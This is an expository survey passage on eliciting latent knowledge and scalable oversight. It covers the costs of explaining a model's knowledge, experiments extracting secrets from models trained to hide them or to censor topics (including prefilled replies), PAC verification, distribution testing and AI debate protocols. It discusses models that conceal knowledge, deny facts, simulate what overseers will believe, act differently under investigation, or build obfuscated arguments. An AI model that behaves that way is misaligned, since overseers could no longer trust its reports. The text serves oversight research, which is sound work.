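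The condition is much stricter than polynomial time, which ignores constant factors. Suppose the predictor costs $100 million to train, and explaining what it has learned costs a hundred times as much. Theorists would not count that factor as an obstacle, but few companies could pay the $10 billion. A reporter that costs $10 million adds only 10% to the cost of the predictor, and doubling the reporter's cost adds another $10 million. A safeguard that changes only the reporter is therefore much easier to afford than one that makes the predictor harder to train.

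The size of a training corpus suggests how far people are from deriving a model's knowledge themselves. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 11.25 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,600 years to read them all.

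A team of about 375,000 people, each reading for 2,000 hours, could finish the work in a year, and at $20 an hour their wages would come to $15 billion. But each person would have read only 30 million words, and nobody would be in a position to notice a regularity spread across different people's portions. In the example about wars between democracies, Ann missed such a regularity even though she remembered all the wars herself.

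Reading is also the smaller part of the work. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A person doing one operation a second would need more than a million times the age of the universe to finish. Computers can do it in weeks or months, but they would produce another copy of the model, which people would understand no better than the first.

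### Weights as data

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. An overseer with the training data, the training program and a record of its random choices could in principle recompute them exactly, so by the entropy test a copy of the weights would add no information. But for the 8-billion-parameter model, the copy is a very valuable hint, because a file of about 16 gigabytes saves the overseer 7.2 × 10²³ operations. For an overseer without the training data, the weights may also supply missing data.

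| What the overseer has | Do these data determine the model's output? | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights and the input | Yes | About 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token |
| The training data, program, random choices and input | Yes | About 7.2 × 10²³ operations to recreate the weights |
| The weights but not the input | Generally not | No amount is enough |

The figures are for the same 8-billion-parameter model, and "output" means its probabilities for the next token. In the last row, the AI system may have looked through a camera whose footage the overseer never received. The overseer can compute what the model would conclude from any given footage, but it would need the actual footage to compute what the model did conclude. Likewise, a copy of the system made before it opened the envelope does not contain the number on the slip.

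An overseer who reads the model perfectly may still be uncertain about the state of the world. Suppose the predictor's calculations imply a 90% chance that the diamond is gone, and that this is the best estimate anyone could make from the available data. An overseer who extracted that estimate would still have about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the same as for the coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Reducing it would require new data, such as an inspection of the vault, rather than more computation.

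The weights and the input also determine what the model represents internally, so in the entropy sense, an overseer with both already has the model's latent knowledge. The overseer still needs a way to translate the internal numbers into a statement about the diamond, and that translation may take a lot of computation.

### Facts that cannot serve as labels

Christiano had earlier described the difficulty as one of "inaccessible information". *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates it with a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts where the planets will be many days ahead. The network must contain some of the regularity that Newton described, but it outputs only positions.

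In Christiano's sense, information is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly would also output it correctly. People can check what Alice says tomorrow but not what she is thinking, and they can read a bank statement more easily than they can find out whether the money is there. A model may predict Alice's words by representing her thoughts, yet nobody can reward it for describing those thoughts correctly. If people reward descriptions that sound plausible and consistent, training may produce a model that works out which answer they will believe, much as the human simulator does.

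Missing data and missing computation can both make a fact inaccessible. The planets' observed positions contain most of the information needed to identify the law of gravity, and people could test a proposed law against them, so finding the law is mostly a matter of computation. But Alice's words may fit several trains of thought, and then no amount of computation on them would show which one was hers.

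It is also unclear when information inside a model amounts to knowledge. The mutual information between an observer's data D and a fact Y is H(Y) − H(Y|D), which measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about the fact. Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, argues that knowledge is not just mutual information. If a computer tracks an object, tiny physical differences in the computer's casing may also carry information about where the object is, and a rock carries complete information about itself. But neither can use this information to achieve anything.

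Trained models raise the same difficulty. By the data processing inequality, the weights cannot contain more information about the world than the training data and whatever else went into the training. Yet people say that the model knows the capital of France, and they don't say this of a hard disk that holds the training data. One response is that the traces in the casing would disappear if the measurements were slightly less precise, whereas the computer's record would survive. Another, based on V-information, is to count only information that a particular observer can use. But then the amount of knowledge depends on the observer. For example, the later stages of a model's own calculation may use a representation that the overseer's tools cannot read.

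Christiano and colleagues work without a formal definition. They look for clear cases in which a model answers a plain question about the world incorrectly, even though it could not have made such accurate predictions unless some feature of its calculations tracked the right answer.

### Experiments on knowledge that models do not state

To measure hidden knowledge, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, pair every right answer with every wrong one. They define a model's knowledge of an answer as the share of pairs in which a given scoring method ranks the right answer higher.

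Three of their methods use only the model's output probabilities. These are the probability of generating an answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer true when asked. The fourth uses a probe, a simple classifier they trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its input is the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text.

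Gekhman and colleagues asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidate answers included two right ones and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking answers by the model's probability of generating them put the right answer higher in three pairs, compared with five when the model was asked and all eight when the probe was used.

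Across all questions, the probe's average score was 40% higher in relative terms than the best output-based method's. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3. On about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

In those cases, Gekhman and colleagues had to add the right answer to the list. When they chose the answer that the probe scored highest among those the model had produced, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. With the missing right answers added, it reached 32.0%. Some of the hidden knowledge therefore resembles being able to check a factorization but not find one. An overseer who does not know the answer cannot add it to the list and would need another source of candidates.

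In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to keep secrets. The first gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The second follows an instruction written in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but does not reveal what it says. The third adapts its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret.

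In the second family, the prompt contained the encoded instruction, and Base64 needs no secret key, so the prompt determined the answer. The researchers chose an auditor that could not decode Base64, so it was missing computation. In the third family, a neutral question and a refusal to answer it contained nothing about the user's gender, so an auditor that saw only these was missing data.

The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, with words such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With this help, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for both the gender and the encoded instruction. The technique was much less effective for the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed. Tools for reading the model's activations also helped in the first two cases, but less than this technique did. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret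 in its calculations, in which case its activations may not contain the secret.

Those researchers had planted the secrets themselves in a single round of training, and secrets that arise in other ways may be harder to extract. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that Chinese developers had trained to censor political subjects. They used GPT-5.2 to generate 960 questions on topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong, then chose 90 test questions from those that one censored model had answered least accurately. They also used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 relevant facts. Two Qwen3 models then answered each test question ten times.

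The smaller of the two revealed 26% of the facts over its ten answers. After further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. The examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have had them already. A simpler method, filling the prompt with 16 truthful answers to other questions, also worked, including on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Even irrelevant conversations in the prompt had some effect, so the method may work less by encouraging honesty than by disrupting the model's self-censorship.

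Casademunt and colleagues also showed the censored model its own answers as if another system had written them. The model classified them as true or false almost as accurately as an uncensored model did.

No technique removed all the false statements, so an overseer who didn't already have the facts would have received a fuller account that still mixed true and false claims. Casademunt and colleagues could count the errors because they had a list of facts to compare with, and Gekhman and colleagues likewise had the correct answers. The experiments are good evidence that models hold facts they do not state, but they cannot directly test the case where nobody has the answers.

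### Weak labels and internal states

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels examples for a stronger model, in the hope that the model will learn to answer correctly where the supervisor could not. Training the SmartVault reporter on easy cases uses much the same idea. The labels cannot contain facts that the supervisor lacks, so at most they can bring out something the model already has.

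Weak-to-strong training can help with both missing computation and missing data. If a model has found a security flaw that its reviewer had no time to find, training it on easier flaws may lead it to report the hard one. If it has seen footage that the overseer never received, training it to describe shared footage accurately may lead it to describe the rest. But this training doesn't give the overseer a way to check the new answers, and it can't supply facts the model lacks. For example, if nobody has recorded the acidity that determines whether a protein binds, training on old labels won't reveal it.

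*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a variation in which the model is told during training how good the oversight is in each case, from poor to good. Users then ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator, and the model extrapolates from the trend it saw in training. But if the evaluators in training range from careless to careful, the model could extrapolate to a perfectly careful person who still sees only the camera footage.

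Reading internal states helps in a different way, by giving the overseer more data. Activations can settle a question that the model's outputs leave open, as they sometimes did with the user's gender. They can also save computation, because the model has already computed its conclusion. But the overseer still has to interpret them. This would be fairly easy if a single neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues worry about cases where the diamond corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals. A tool complicated enough to compute that function might also be able to produce the pattern researchers are looking for when it isn't in the model.

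A recent approach is to train one model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), these oracles can recover facts that the other model learned in training and that appear nowhere in the input text. But the paper focuses on how an oracle can acquire blind spots for particular concepts. An overseer who relies on an oracle therefore needs to check its answers too.

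For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many different reporters and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. The overseer would not need to know which reporter was the direct translator. This could catch problems that most reporters miss, but it would not help if they all simulated people.

### Oversight as a cost per label

People may be unable to understand the transistor trick with any realistic amount of effort. They could understand many other cases given enough time, but there are too many of them. Suppose AI agents submit 10,000 code changes a month to a company with ten reviewers, each of whom works 160 hours a month. The reviewers could spend a month on any one change, but if they review them all, they have an average of 9.6 minutes for each.

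On this view, the purpose of an oversight method is to make judgments more accurate without extra effort, or to reach the same accuracy with less effort. An assistant that cuts a five-hour check to ten minutes would be valuable even if it found nothing the reviewers could not have found alone.

The argument for concentrating on such cases is that the first AI systems capable of serious harm may not be much more intelligent than people. A project that spent its entire budget on understanding one action by such a system would probably succeed, but it could easily miss the problem if the budget had to cover every action. Checking a sufficiently subtle action would cost more than the whole project, so whether the check was possible in principle would make no practical difference.

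There is some evidence that larger models learn more from each example in reinforcement learning. If so, it may be better for a developer to collect fewer, more careful labels. The same 1,600 hours would cover 100 labels of 16 hours each. Delay matters as well as total hours, because agents may have to wait for approval before they can act, and training works less well when labels arrive late.

A budget can cover both kinds of gap, since reviewers' hours, computer time and a trip to the vault all cost money. But to spend the money well, the company needs some idea of which gap it faces. If the danger in a code change depends on another program, the company may waste money on twenty more hours of reviewing the change when it might be able to get a copy of that program for almost nothing.

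Some data can be collected only if someone arranges it in advance. If no camera covered the back of the vault during a robbery, the company cannot buy the footage afterwards, though it could have installed a second camera beforehand. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. A system that searches for plans with good-looking footage may also find plans that get past the new camera.

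## Proof systems for a verifier who also lacks data

A company that lacks the resources to check every answer itself could ask the AI system for proof. If the answer is a pair of prime factors, the company can check it by multiplying them. If it is a formal proof, a short program can check that each line follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. False factors or a false proof would fail the check no matter who supplied them. Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that if the verifier may also ask questions and toss coins, a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

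A report of an observation has no such check. Suppose a proof system let an honest prover convince the overseer that the slip in the envelope has a 3 on it. A dishonest prover whose slip has a 5 could send the same messages. The overseer has no data about the slip, so it could not tell the two cases apart and would accept both. A digital signature would show who made the report and that nobody had altered it, but not that the report was true.

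This argument fails if the overseer has data that depend on the fact in question, because the prover's messages must then fit data that the prover may not have seen. Overseers often have such data for statistical claims. For example, an overseer who cannot check every case to measure a model's error rate can usually check a few chosen at random. A prover may be able to reduce the number of cases the overseer needs to check.

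### PAC verification

Suppose a hospital pays a company to train a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care. The company could give a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training program. But Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, 2020) point out that such a proof doesn't show whether the training data were skewed. Even with good data and correct training, the model might perform badly. The hospital needs to know how well the model will do on its own patients, whatever program produced it.

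Their paper extends interactive proofs to this problem under the name PAC verification, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's standard model of learning from examples. An unknown source produces examples, each with an input and a label of 0 or 1. There is also a fixed class H of rules for predicting the label. Let L(h) be the error rate of a rule h on new examples, and L(H) the lowest error rate that rules in the class can achieve. The verifier wants a rule with

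L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

The verifier and the prover each draw their own examples, and neither sees the other's examples or coin tosses. The prover may have more examples or better access, such as choosing an input and getting its label. They exchange messages, and then the verifier outputs a rule or rejects. The protocol must meet two conditions, where δ is a small allowed probability of failure.

- Completeness: with an honest prover, the verifier outputs a rule that satisfies the inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ.
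- Soundness: with any prover, even one with unlimited computing power, the verifier either rejects or outputs such a rule, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The task is easy if the verifier knows in advance that some rule in the class makes no errors. The verifier then only has to check that the proposed rule's error rate is close to zero, and about 740 random examples are enough to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however large the class. If the verifier doesn't know how well the best rule does, a rule with an error rate of 15% could be nearly the best available or much worse than the best, so the prover also has to show that no other rule in the class does much better.

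### A certificate that errors are unavoidable

Goldwasser and colleagues do this with what they call a certificate of loss. Suppose a factory uses a rule that predicts a machine will fail if its temperature is at or above some cutoff. Of all the readings, 8% are below 60 degrees and were followed by a failure, and another 8% are 70 degrees or above and were not. A cutoff of 60 or more misses every failure in the first group, and a cutoff below 60 gives a false alarm for every reading in the second. Every cutoff therefore has an error rate of at least 8%, and a verifier can confirm the two percentages from a modest random sample.

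Now suppose the factory has d = 10,000 machines, each with its own cutoff. The protocol works as follows.

1. The prover uses its own data to choose a cutoff for every machine. For each machine it also finds two temperatures like the 60 and 70 above, and the share of all readings in each of the two groups. It sends all of this to the verifier.
2. The verifier tries the cutoffs on a small random sample. It rejects if their error rate is clearly more than twice the total error that the certificate shows to be unavoidable.
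3. The verifier sorts a second random sample into 20,001 bins, two for each machine and one for everything else. It rejects if the counts do not fit the shares the prover sent.
4. Otherwise the verifier accepts the cutoffs.

To pass off poor cutoffs, a dishonest prover has to exaggerate the unavoidable error, and then the counts in step 3 do not fit. Step 2 includes a factor of two because a certificate sometimes accounts for only half of the unavoidable error. If the labels are coin tosses, for example, every cutoff is wrong half the time, but the best certificate accounts for an error rate of only 25%. The verifier therefore learns only that the cutoffs' error rate is at most about twice the lowest possible.

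The saving comes from step 3, where the verifier only has to check whether the shares fit as a whole. It can do this by counting how often two samples fall into the same bin. Estimating every share separately would take at least as many samples as there are machines. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples, so about √d samples are enough when ε is fixed, whereas learning the cutoffs without help takes about d.

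This comparison leaves out how the number of samples depends on the accuracy required. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that on the order of √d log d/ε⁶ samples are enough for verifying, while learning takes about d/ε². With 10,000 machines and an ε of 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is about 900 million samples for verifying and 1 million for learning, so the factory would do better to learn the cutoffs itself. Goldwasser and colleagues believe that ε⁶ could be improved to ε², which would reduce the number for verifying to about 92,000.

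### How much a prover can save

Results of this kind measure the flexibility of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. A single cutoff can give one reading either label, depending on where it is set, but it cannot predict failure for a lower reading and no failure for a higher one. The class of single-cutoff rules therefore has VC dimension 1, and the class with a separate cutoff for each of 10,000 machines has VC dimension 10,000. Learning a class of VC dimension d without a prover takes about d/ε² examples.

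Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that a verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples for every such class. They point out in the journal version of July 2026 that this bound holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows the source completely. A prover can therefore reduce the dependence on d from linear to √d at best.

The proof uses d equally common inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In one case, all labels are fair coin tosses, so every rule has an error rate of 50%. In the other, each input has a preferred label that occurs, say, 60% of the time, so the best rule has an error rate of 40%. If the verifier doesn't know which labels are preferred, one label from each input looks like a coin toss in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the verifier has to see the same input twice. Two labels for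 the same input agree 50% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second, so the verifier needs many such pairs.

Mutreja and Shafer also give a protocol that nearly reaches this limit for rules that predict 1 on a union of d intervals of the number line and 0 elsewhere. The prover divides the line into about d/ε pieces that are equally likely to contain an example, and sends a simplified description of the data in each piece. The verifier checks the description against its own samples, then uses it to find the best union of intervals. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants, the verifier needs about 32,000 examples, compared with a minimum of 10,000 for any protocol and 1 million for learning without a prover. But the bound for the honest prover is about a trillion examples.

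For some classes, a prover barely reduces the number of samples the verifier needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class with about d² inputs in which every rule labels half of the inputs 1 and half 0. If the correct label is always 1, the best rule is the one that labels the rarest inputs 0, so the verifier has to find out which inputs are rare. That takes on the order of d samples, nearly as many as learning. The result applies only if the verifier must output a rule from the class.

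### Hiding a known answer among the questions

A prover can also help a verifier that cannot choose which inputs get labeled. Many rules, including small decision trees, are easy to learn for someone who can choose inputs and get their labels, but seem infeasible to learn from random examples alone. In another protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier has only random examples and asks the prover to label the inputs it would have chosen. Its questions include some inputs whose labels it already has, and the prover cannot tell which ones.

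*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general technique. Suppose the verifier asks 100 questions and has the answer to one of them. A prover who lies about one question has a 99% chance of escaping detection. But if the verifier repeats the process 300 times with new questions, a prover who lies once each time has only about a 5% chance. The technique gives a protocol for rules that depend on only k of n input bits, and the number of examples the verifier needs does not grow with n.

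Gur and colleagues also show that if the honest prover may have unlimited computing power, about 1/ε labelled examples are enough for any class of rules. This is compatible with the √d minimum because the two results make different assumptions about labels. Gur and colleagues assume that a fixed function determines every label, so the verifier can catch a lie with a single trusted label. In the proof of the √d minimum, labels are partly random. Two genuine labels for the same input can differ, so a mismatch does not show that the prover lied.

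A question about whether a program crashes on a given input usually has one answer, so an overseer can test the responses by hiding a few known cases among the questions. Patients with the same symptoms may differ in whether they recover, and then the overseer needs enough cases to compare frequencies.

### Proofs about a whole distribution

In 2018, Chiesa and Gur began to study proofs about the distribution that data is drawn from. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* that this distribution replaces the shared input of an ordinary interactive proof, but the verifier can only draw samples from it.

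Suppose a machine prints 12-digit codes, of which there are k = 10¹², and its maker claims all are equally likely. The overseer suspects the machine uses only half of the codes but does not know which half. Among 10,000 printed codes, the chance of a repeat is about 1 in 20,000 if the maker is right and 1 in 10,000 if the overseer is right, so there will almost certainly be no repeats either way. Among 10 million codes, there will be about 50 matching pairs if the maker is right and 100 if the overseer is right, which is a clear difference. Repeats start to appear at around √k samples, which is a million here, and a test for uniformity needs at least roughly that many.

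A prover cannot reduce the number of samples the overseer needs to test whether the codes are uniform. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, credit the following argument to Chiesa and Gur. Suppose a protocol let an honest prover convince the overseer, with far fewer samples, that the codes are uniform. Because the overseer already has a full description of the uniform distribution, it could, with enough computation, simulate the honest prover and run the protocol alone. If the codes are uniform, the simulated prover would be as convincing as a real one. If they are far from uniform, no prover can convince the overseer, including the simulated one. The overseer could then test for uniformity with fewer samples than the test requires, which is impossible.

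The prover could offer only computation here, which cannot make up for the missing samples. For the same reason, a prover cannot get around the √d minimum, since a verifier can imitate a source of coin-toss labels by tossing coins.

The result is different if the prover knows something about the source that the overseer could not work out. Suppose the maker claims a particular value for the entropy of the codes, the number of codes in use, or the distance from uniform. Without a prover, estimating any of these takes on the order of k/log k samples, or about 36 billion for the 12-digit codes. Herman and Rothblum showed in 2022 that with a prover, about √k samples are enough, or about a million. Their method works for any property that stays the same when the codes are renamed. But Canonne and colleagues note that it reveals enough for the verifier to learn how many codes occur with each frequency.

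The prover must not see the verifier's samples in advance. If the verifier may send only random bits that are independent of its samples, the best protocol that Du and colleagues report takes about k^(2/3) samples, or 100 million, and it is not known whether fewer would be enough. Better access to the source can reduce the number of samples. If the verifier can, for example, request a random code from any set it chooses, the number can fall to a fixed power of log k, and log₂ k is only 40 here.

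### Proving that data are not uniform

Canonne and colleagues object that these protocols require the verifier to have too many samples. A customer who wants to buy a dataset is unlikely to have a million records from it already. A seller would also usually rather prove that the data are *not* uniform, since anyone can produce uniform data for free. The verifier needs only a constant number of samples to check that claim, however large k is.

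A test like the earlier one for non-isomorphic graphs shows why. The overseer secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to show the maker a code from the machine or one the overseer made up at random, and the maker has to say which it was. If the machine uses only half of the possible codes and the maker knows which half, the maker can answer "machine" for codes in that half and "random" for the others, and be right 75% of the time. If the machine's codes are uniform, nobody can do better than 50%.

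Suppose the overseer repeats this 100 times and accepts if the maker gets at least 63 right. An honest maker passes more than 99% of the time, and a dishonest one passes less than 1% of the time. The test uses about 50 codes from the machine, and would use the same number if the codes had 100 digits. The overseer cannot take the maker's role because it does not know which codes are in use.

| Claim about a source with 10¹² possible codes | Trusted samples needed without a prover | Trusted samples needed with a prover |
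|---|---|---|
| The codes are uniform and not far from it | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| The entropy, number of codes in use or distance from uniform has a given value | About 36 billion | About 1 million |
| The codes are far from uniform and not merely close to it | About 36 billion | A fixed number, such as 50 |

The large figures are orders of magnitude that leave out constants and some logarithmic factors.

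### Counting only differences that a limited observer can detect

For strings of n bits, k is 2ⁿ, so a test for uniformity takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples. With n = 100, that is about 10¹⁵ samples, which would take almost 36 years to collect at a million a second. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, reduce this number by asking for less. They fix a class F of yes-or-no tests, called distinguishers, and count only the differences that one of those tests can detect. The distance between distributions P and Q is then the largest value of

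|P(f says yes) − Q(f says yes)| for any f in F.

In one of their examples, each string records the medical features of a patient with a certain disease. Suppose the features are uniformly distributed in the general population. If they are also uniformly distributed among the patients, they do not help predict the disease. A doctor would want to know whether some simple rule picks out a group that is over-represented among the patients. A difference that only an extremely complicated rule could detect would be of little use.

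If F has VC dimension d, about d/ε² samples are enough to detect any difference larger than ε. Suppose F contains every rule that depends on at most three of 100 yes-or-no features. There are 161,700 ways to choose three features and 256 possible rules for each choice, so F has at most about 41 million rules. With about 4,200 patients, the observed frequency of a "yes" is within 5 percentage points of the true one for every rule at once, with 95% confidence. The doctor looks for a rule whose observed frequency differs by more than 5 points from the one expected under uniformity. This finds any rule whose true gap is above 10 points, using 4,200 patients instead of 10¹⁵.

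Computers can easily try 41 million rules. But suppose F contains every circuit with 1,000 two-input logic gates. There are at most about 2^24,200 such circuits, so by the same calculation about 3.4 million samples would be enough. No computer could try all of those circuits, though. Bun and colleagues give fast methods for several specific classes, but some of their general results guarantee only that the samples are sufficient. Weakening the test therefore removes most of the shortage of data and leaves a large computation.

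The weaker test also accepts some sources that are far from uniform. If a pseudorandom generator stretches a 50-bit seed to 100 bits, at most one in 2⁵⁰ of the possible 100-bit strings can occur, but the source still passes if no test in F can distinguish its output from coin tosses. This makes no difference if the overseer uses the data to choose among simple rules, but someone who used the strings as secret keys would be at risk from an attacker with more computing power.

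Bun and colleagues connect this kind of testing to PAC verification in both directions. Suppose a prover sends a description of the data, as in the protocol for unions of intervals. The verifier only needs every rule in the class to have nearly the same error rate on the description as on the real data, because the best rule for one is then nearly the best for the other. Whether a rule makes an error on an example is a yes-or-no test, so a tester for bounded distinguishers can check that the error rates nearly match. Bun and colleagues use this method to obtain new protocols for unions of intervals and of multidimensional boxes. Conversely, they show that certain verification protocols yield such testers for a restricted set of distributions.

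The general bound of d/ε² samples is no lower than the number needed for learning, so a prover reduces the data the verifier needs only where some tester uses fewer samples.

### Where the trusted samples come from

In all of these models, the prover can reduce the number of trusted samples the verifier needs, but not to zero. The models assume that the verifier's samples come from the source in question and that the prover has not tampered with them. If the prover supplied the samples, it could invent a source, draw samples from it and prove true statements about it, which would leave the overseer in the same position as with the envelope.

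Canonne and colleagues suggest that when the buyer needs only a few samples, the seller could commit to the dataset in advance. A cryptographic commitment would stop the seller from changing records after learning which ones the buyer wants to inspect. But it would only ensure that the inspected records come from the seller's original dataset, and the seller could have made up the patients in it. To find out whether the records are true, the buyer needs contact with the patients or with someone who has examined them.

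An overseer of an AI system can sometimes get trusted samples by choosing cases at random and investigating them thoroughly. The expense may limit how many it can get. For example, an overseer may be able to afford fifty laboratory tests of proteins but not a million. The cases must also come from the same source as the ones the overseer cares about. If the system behaves differently when it detects an investigation, the sample shows only how it behaves under investigation.

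Even with good samples, these protocols give guarantees about rates, not individual cases. Suppose an overseer has verified that at most 1% of a system's 10,000 monthly code changes contain a security flaw. Up to 100 changes could still be flawed, and the proof does not show which ones.

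## What debate can settle when the judge lacks facts

A second AI system could help an overseer find the remaining flawed code changes if it were rewarded for exposing the first system's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base debate on this idea in *AI safety via debate*. The two systems take turns making short statements, then the judge picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

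### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 32. The right answer is 11, but Alice says 12. The judge can add and can tell whether one small number is prime, but has no time to test them all. Alice must say how many of her primes are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

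| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 27 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 27 is prime, and the judge refutes it by dividing 27 by 3. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. If her total and both counts had been right, Bob would have had no false claim to pick. For all numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the procedure takes 100 halvings, and the judge still tests only one number.

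With a polynomial-time judge and debaters who have unlimited computation, debate can settle any yes-or-no problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Shamir showed that a single prover can do the same, but his proof turns the computation into algebra. Nobody can do that with a human judgment, such as whether a summary is fair, so a second debater is still needed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem fails if the computation can consult a black box, a source that gives answers without showing how it reached them. Debate still works because the judge can consult the black box about the one step in dispute.

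Bob must also be able to find the false part of Alice's argument. Suppose Alice claims that the 2,048-bit product of two primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know that one of her claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses this example to explain obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can easily produce a flawed argument whose flaw nobody can feasibly locate. The judge could run the quick test too, so this lie would do little harm, but many questions have no such test.

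### Debaters with limited computation

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computation. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other names one step that they think is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the step calls for human judgment, the judge queries an oracle. The oracle also represents search results and camera and sensor readings, and it is assumed to be available to both debaters and the judge. During training, the debaters predict what a person would say, and only the judge's queries go to real people. The number of those queries does not grow with the length of the computation.

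That fixed number can still be very large. People disagree, so one version of the protocol has an oracle whose answers are partly random, and Alice must state the probability of each answer. For example, she might exclude a study from a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, claiming that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters and compares their answers with her figure.

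Small errors in many such figures can add up. The guarantee therefore depends on a number K, which limits how much a change in the oracle's probabilities can change the probability of the final answer. Even if K is 1, the judge has to check Alice's figure to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million answers in the published protocol. The proof's constants are generous, but even an ordinary poll would need about 350,000 answers for that precision. Alice must also write out an argument that people could in principle have checked in full.

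Prover–estimator debate avoids writing everything out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Suppose she divides the possible factors up to the square root of the 2,048-bit number into 1,000 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. If neither debater has any idea which range contains the smaller prime, Bob can give each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true while remaining certain that one is false. Alice gains almost nothing by challenging him because she cannot find a probability that is far off, so Bob can win without finding the factor.

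Bob can also use low probabilities to defeat a true argument that depends on every subclaim being right. An honest Alice is therefore sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have only a limited effect on the conclusion. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published studies are sound and support it. If Alice says 66 do but the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. Bob has a better than one in four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance with ten checks. If she says only 50 do, a single error could overturn the claim, and Bob might have to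 check all 50. In the new protocol, Bob wins if he shows that her argument is this sensitive to error. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and they debate that one.

The saving grows with the number of levels. If Alice supports each subclaim with 99 more, down to a third level, the bottom level has 970,299 claims. Bob's chance of reaching a false one is still at least 1 in 64 if every level is as stable as the example with 66 studies. The guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. Under the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on each individual question, whatever the other does.

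Both protocols again let all parties query the human-judgment oracle, which decides the last round. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats this oracle as a black box can do substantially better on the same problem. They add that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment this way, so further progress requires knowing more about how people judge.

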